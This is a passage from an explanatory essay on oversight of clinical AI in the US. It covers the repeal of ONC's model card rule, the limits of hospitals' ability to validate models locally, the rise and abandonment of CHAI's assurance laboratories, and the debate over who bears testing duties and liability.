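ONC, the office that certifies health record software, required a version of this disclosure in a rule called HTI-1. The rule took effect on March 11, 2024, and vendors had to comply from December 31 that year, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The rule covers predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts or readmission scores, that vendors supply as part of certified software.

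For each such tool, the vendor has to give users 31 "source attributes," which people in the field usually call a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
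- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

Vendors must also apply risk management to these tools. ONC set no minimum performance standard, so a vendor can comply by disclosing a mediocre result. Still, a hospital that knew what was in the training data could judge whether its own patients resembled those in the data and decide what to test first.

ONC proposed to drop all this in December 2025, in a wider deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The law firm Reed Smith reported in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI. ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* lists December 28, 2026 as the effective date for most of it. The model card requirement will have lasted just under two years.

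ONC scaled back other parts of the proposal, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. It still removed the model card requirement, although a large majority of the public comments on that point opposed removal. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also removes the duties to manage risk and to keep the disclosures up to date.

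According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's three reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first reason is true but doesn't prove much. Some commenters answered that the model cards' real readers are the people who buy software and check its safety, and doctors were never likely to study a list of training data during a shift. On cost, the government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

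The third reason is the weakest. Congress and the FDA have left much decision support outside device review. Nonalgorithmic notes that only the discrimination rule is left for those tools. Vendors still have one federal reason to disclose, because a maker that reveals too little can lose the exemption from device review. But that matters only if the FDA enforces the condition, and the agency has been enforcing less in 2026.

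Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large academic hospital can probably insist on this, but a small one that depends on a single records vendor has little bargaining power.

The 2022 study of Epic's documents shows that Shah's group saw value in fuller disclosure, but it came out before either rule and isn't evidence of what Shah thinks about the repeal.

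### Whether hospitals can do the testing

Robert Califf, who then headed the FDA, made the bluntest objection to local testing. Tahir quotes him telling an agency panel on AI that, as far as he could tell, no US health system was capable of validating an algorithm put into use in clinical care.

Survey data suggest this is exaggerated, at least if "validate" is defined loosely. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 65 percent of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent said they had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent said they had checked for bias. These answers were self-reported, and a yes could mean anything from a silent trial of several months to a few hours' work in a spreadsheet. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to say yes.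 Most of the hospitals with models got them from their records vendor, so they are the customers who lose the model card.

Shah has supplied some of the best evidence for the objection. He told Tahir that auditing the two end-of-life models at Stanford had taken 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. He also asked whether AI would be viable if it improved access and care but raised the cost of care by 20 percent.

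The working hours an audit requires are less daunting than the months it takes to finish. At about 58 hours a model, a hospital with 50 models could audit each of them once a year with one and a half full-time staff. That estimate is surely too low for most places, since Stanford's team already had the skills and the audit left out most of what a FURM assessment includes. The clinicians the researchers surveyed most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as the obstacles, and hiring an analyst wouldn't fix either. A model can also change a good deal during a ten-month audit.

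Testing also takes about as long however many patients the model will see. For 50,000 patients, 58 hours of testing comes to four seconds each, but for 1,000 it comes to three and a half minutes each, which may be more time than the tool saves.

Shah's worry about cost weakens the strongest version of his case for local testing, in which every hospital tests every model repeatedly. A hospital that can't afford this will either use models untested or go without models that might have helped, and the 2023 letter doesn't say which is worse. The worry doesn't affect his claim that a model's performance varies from place to place. Cost is also a reason for some local testing, because the cost of checking a tool is part of the cost of the tool, and only the hospital can work out whether the total is worth paying. A FURM assessment includes a financial projection for this purpose.

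Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model precisely, a problem that money doesn't solve. Suppose one of them runs the model from the worked example on 2,000 patients a year, of whom 2 percent, or 40, have the condition. If the model catches 32 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. After a year of careful testing, the hospital still couldn't tell a good model from a mediocre one. It would have to pool its results with other hospitals or rely on someone else's test, which is part of the appeal of the shared laboratories that Shah went on to propose.

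## Who should test health AI and who should answer for it

### The proposal for assurance laboratories

In December 2023, Shah and colleagues proposed in JAMA that hospitals should share much of the testing. Government and private bodies would jointly set up a national network of assurance laboratories to test health AI models and publish reports on them. They wrote that medicine already had plenty of guidance on evaluating AI, but that the country had no public mechanism for applying it to the models hospitals use.

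*Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2024) reports a complaint that published trials each used different criteria, so readers could hardly compare two algorithms. It also reports a call for the same rigour for models that no regulator reviews, including some that detect disease early, automate billing or schedule patients.

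The laboratories could offer several levels of evaluation, which Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* quotes from the paper:

- a technical test of a model's performance and bias for one specific use
- a breakdown of its performance for different groups of patients
- a prospective test of whether staff can and will use it, plus a simulation of what would follow from its output, given particular policies and limits on staff time

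The simulation is much like the one in Stanford's FURM assessment. In the other tests, a laboratory's advantage would be having more patients. With 1,000 cases, it could measure a sensitivity of 80 percent to within about 2.5 percentage points, far more precisely than a small hospital could with 40.

Sharing would also save labour. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 58 hours on one product, as Stanford did on each end-of-life model, they would spend 58,000 hours, or about 29 years of one person's work. Thirty laboratories could do it with less than one year of one person's work in total. The saving would be smaller in practice, because each hospital would still have to check its own workflow.

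Shah and his coauthors considered a public national registry of the results. The laboratories could also monitor models over time, help developers fix problems such as bias, and offer "services supporting federal regulation." The coauthors included two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, who then headed ONC. The proposal was not government policy, but its critics later cited the two officials' involvement.

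The paper weighed four alternatives: local laboratories, laboratories run by the national government, commercial ones, and help for developers to test their products locally. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, small hospitals would fall behind the big academic centres if every provider built its own laboratory, and laboratories run by large AI developers would be ethically awkward. Shah and his co-authors suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches.

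The proposal is slightly at odds with the Nature Medicine letter that Shah co-signed the same year, which called for replacing external validation. A laboratory's report would be an external validation for nearly every hospital. By the letter's reasoning, a hospital would still need to run its own test after a good report, but a hospital with no data scientists would be strongly tempted to skip it.

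### Objections to the laboratories

CHAI, the coalition Shah co-founded, took up the idea. It relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024 under Brian Anderson, a former family doctor and one of the paper's co-authors. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that Anderson expected about 30 laboratories that year and planned to publish their report cards in a public registry.

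Start-ups objected almost at once. Reader (2024) reported in Politico that they and their investors, who had no part in the planning, feared the laboratories would unfairly benefit whoever ran them. They were mostly worried about Google and Microsoft, both CHAI members, but the concern also applies to hospitals. Duke Health AI Governance's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford as places where CHAI would set up laboratories. A source told Fierce Healthcare that the same three were among the most prolific developers of medical algorithms. Stanford, Shah's employer, could therefore have ended up testing its competitors' algorithms.

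In June 2024, Republican lawmakers asked the FDA what part it played in the laboratories and how their role differed from its own power to authorise devices. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the lawmakers supported CHAI's objectives but warned the agency against outsourcing its responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small companies a place in its governance. Tazbaz and Tripathi resigned as non-voting members of CHAI's board the next month. Tripathi cited his new post as the health department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to take part at that level.

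CHAI replied that its biggest members would not be validating their smaller competitors' technology. It also drafted rules for certifying independent laboratories, which CHAI (2024) published that October. At a members' meeting the same month, a CHAI employee pointed to manufacturing, where a laboratory may test its own products if it discloses its interests in great detail. With disclosure, a start-up would know if a competitor was testing its product, but it would still need another laboratory to go to. It could find one in a network of 30, but probably not in the first year, when CHAI expected to have two.

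Companies and health systems also worried that their intellectual property would leak if they worked with a laboratory inside a competing institution. CHAI later adopted a partial technical solution, in which the model runs inside a secure environment on records stripped of patients' identities.

Attendees at the meeting did not settle who should pay for testing. If the developer pays, it may expect an endorsement in return. If the hospital pays, the quality of the testing depends on the hospital's budget, and the small hospitals that most need the laboratories can least afford them. One doctor suggested splitting the bill, with the developer's share growing over time, but others pointed out that the developer would add its share to the price. Health AI products also differ widely, and one attendee compared them to a microwave, a boat and an aeroplane. A laboratory that specialised in one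 kind might not find enough customers to survive.

### How CHAI dropped them

The Biden administration kept promoting the laboratories until its last days. CHAI had given up on them by about the start of President Trump's second term but did not announce this until June 2025. Even then, Anderson told members at a meeting at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead."

CHAI came closest to producing a laboratory in May 2025, when it certified a partnership in which the software company BeeKeeperAI would test heart failure models on data from two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* noted that the partnership could not provide local validation for health systems. Most of the companies CHAI recruited next sold software for managing AI tools that a hospital already had.

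Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had assumed doctors and nurses would most want testing before purchase, but that they turned out to want monitoring after deployment. He recalled a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more.

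His account is plausible, but it is about demand. Hospitals that already run dozens of tools will naturally ask for help monitoring them, while those that have bought nothing because they can't tell good products from bad are less likely to take part. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI gave a different explanation, that it had rushed to define deliverables before its members agreed on a goal.

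Shah, whose Stanford profile still lists him on CHAI's board, does not seem to have published a response. In its statement, CHAI said that "some of our founders" had favoured laboratories but did not name them. Shah had asked for continued monitoring since 2023, in both the letter and the JAMA paper, so he could easily support CHAI's new focus without agreeing that the laboratories were a mistake.

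The harshest attack on CHAI came in October 2025, months after it had changed course. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, wrote in the Washington Examiner that CHAI was trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and that its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial guidance. They said the department would not let CHAI or any other private group "operate as an implicitly government-backed regulator or policymaker," or make taxpayers fund laboratories that the department could not hold accountable. Amazon and Microsoft then left CHAI. Anderson said the article surprised him because CHAI had met the new administration several times, always at the government's request.

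O'Neill and Makary had a fair point about accountability. If a poor report from a private laboratory can keep a product out of most hospitals, the laboratory has something like a regulator's power, but its owners don't answer to voters or Congress. CHAI never had that power, because the network never opened. Their point also supports using government laboratories, which Shah and his co-authors had listed as an alternative. The Biden administration had leaned towards industry testing because the FDA lacked staff and money, and O'Neill and Makary's objection doesn't solve that shortage.

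### The JAMA Summit report

The October 2025 JAMA report *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, by Angus, Khera and colleagues, has a rather different plan. It discusses how to evaluate, regulate and monitor health AI. Shah and Anderson both signed it, but it has so many signatories that it is weak evidence of what Shah in particular thinks.

According to the report's section "Who Is Responsible?", nobody clearly is responsible. For a tool that needs FDA review, the developer does the first evaluation, which may not measure effects on patients' health. For an exempt tool, the developer tends to test whatever it advertises, so a company selling billing software will show that revenue went up. Many hospitals can't run thorough studies of their own, and government grants cover only some of the need.

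Angus and colleagues think that nobody can fully evaluate a tool's effect on health until it is in use. The laboratories would have done most of their work before that point. The summit report moves the main test into ordinary care, and asks for four things:

1. Developers, hospitals, regulators and patients should work together through a tool's whole life.
2. Researchers should develop faster methods for measuring effects on health, as well as safety.
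3. The country should build a nationally representative store of health data, and later a platform on which many hospitals could run studies together.
4. Government should use incentives, including federal money, to make this happen.

Cost is the main reason for wanting new methods. To test whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat, researchers had to enrol more than 400,000 people. Other industries routinely give customers one of two versions of a product at random and compare the results, but hospitals rarely run such experiments. With a shared platform, 50 hospitals could switch on an alert in randomly chosen wards and compare patients' outcomes with those in the other wards. Such a study could answer Shah's question about benefit, which testing a model on past records cannot do.

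The plan would also give small hospitals access to the evidence if the platform included them. But it needs federal funding and would take years to build, and hospitals are buying tools now. It also doesn't specify who must act if the partners don't cooperate. The authors write that health AI has no overall structure of incentives or accountability.

### Duties to test and legal liability

Shah's papers imply a division of duties among vendors, government and hospitals, though he has not published it as a scheme. Most of the duties of vendors and government come from the laboratory proposal. The hospital's duties come from the local validation letter and from *President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Mello, Shah and Char, 2023), which discusses the challenges for health care organisations as they took on new responsibilities for governing AI.

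| | Duty to test | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Test the model, submit it to independent evaluation, fix the faults | Lawsuits over a defective product, penalties for deceptive claims |
| Health system | Test on its own patients and workflow, monitor the tool in use | Negligence lawsuits, penalties under discrimination and privacy law |
| Government | Review devices, support shared testing, use the results in regulation | Enforces the law on the other two |

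The right-hand column is a rough summary of American law, and Shah did not propose it. The party that fails in its duty may not be the one that is sued or has to pay. Suppose a vendor updates a sepsis model, the new version misses more cases, the hospital fails to notice for six months, and a patient dies. The vendor should have tested the update, and the hospital should have been monitoring the model. The family may still sue the doctor on duty, who was not responsible for any testing. Who finally pays may depend on whether the hospital agreed by contract to bear such losses.

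Mello, Shah and Char wrote mainly about enforcement. In his order of October 30, 2023, President Biden told federal agencies to vigorously apply existing laws against discrimination, privacy violations and deceptive business practices to AI. Stanford Health Policy, where Mello works, quotes their warning that hospitals and insurers "could find themselves in the bullseye of law-enforcement efforts." President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that instruction but left the laws in place, so a hospital whose algorithm discriminates could still face legal action.

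Shah has criticized the promise that a "human in the loop" will check what an AI system produces. He told the news outlet STAT that this postpones questions of trust and liability, and Stanford DBDS's *Nigam Shah cited in two STAT articles* quotes him calling it "basically a get out of jail free card." If a doctor must approve every output, the company can blame the doctor for any error that gets through, even if the doctor had no time to check.

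In *AMA position 2025 federal government AI action plan*, the American Medical Association asks for rules that apportion liability appropriately and limit physicians' liability for an AI system's errors. In October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals commented on the FDA's generative AI paper. They asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

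This argument is right about some failures and wrong about others. Only the maker can easily find out why a model invents diagnoses, or test a new version before it reaches every customer at once. But if performance depends on the site, as Shah and his co-authors have argued since 2023, the maker can't easily tell whether a particular hospital has enough nurses to answer the alerts. Hospitals also have an obvious interest in making someone else pay for testing. Shah works for a hospital, but his papers still leave much of the testing to hospitals.

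The FDA can give the provider groups only part of what they want. It can demand more evidence from makers, but courts decide who compensates a harmed patient, mostly under state law.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, developers of the underlying models and health systems, told the FDA that clinician oversight should be central to the design of the rules. Good oversight protects patients, but relying on it would amount to the arrangement Shah complained about unless the rules specify how much time and information clinicians must have.

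### Dependence on a few companies

"The maker" may be two companies, one that sells the medical product and another that built the language model it runs on. In Shah's 2024 interview with NEJM AI Grand Rounds, one of the hosts asked how nervous people should be that two large technology companies dominated AI. Shah preferred to call it concern, and said the level of concern should be high. He asked whether the country was willing to hand a crucial part of its infrastructure to "third parties over which there is no national control." He argued that nobody would let two outsiders run the whole electric grid, and that health care may be just as important.

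His alternative was for ten health systems and the five biggest medical publishers to train a public model on their pooled texts and patient records and release it to everyone. He thought this would lower the cost of AI in health care. In another version, three large insurers would fund an open model for tasks such as billing and answering patients, since insurers end up paying for the technology anyway.

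A host asked why health systems would pool their data now when they never had before. Shah answered that this time they would get back a model that could solve their own problems. He admitted that egos and vested interests stood in the way, and called the idea a thought experiment. When the host said it sounded like a project on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory, Shah said the project would take an external shock like Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme.

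A public model would help with testing. A hospital's data scientists could see what had gone into it and keep using one version until they had tested the next. They often can't do either with a supplier's model. They would still have to test the public model on their own patients. Liability would be harder to assign, because a hospital that adapted a free model for its own wards would have no vendor to share the blame. Health systems would also have to agree on who pays for the model, and CHAI's members had not managed to agree on who would pay for a few laboratories.
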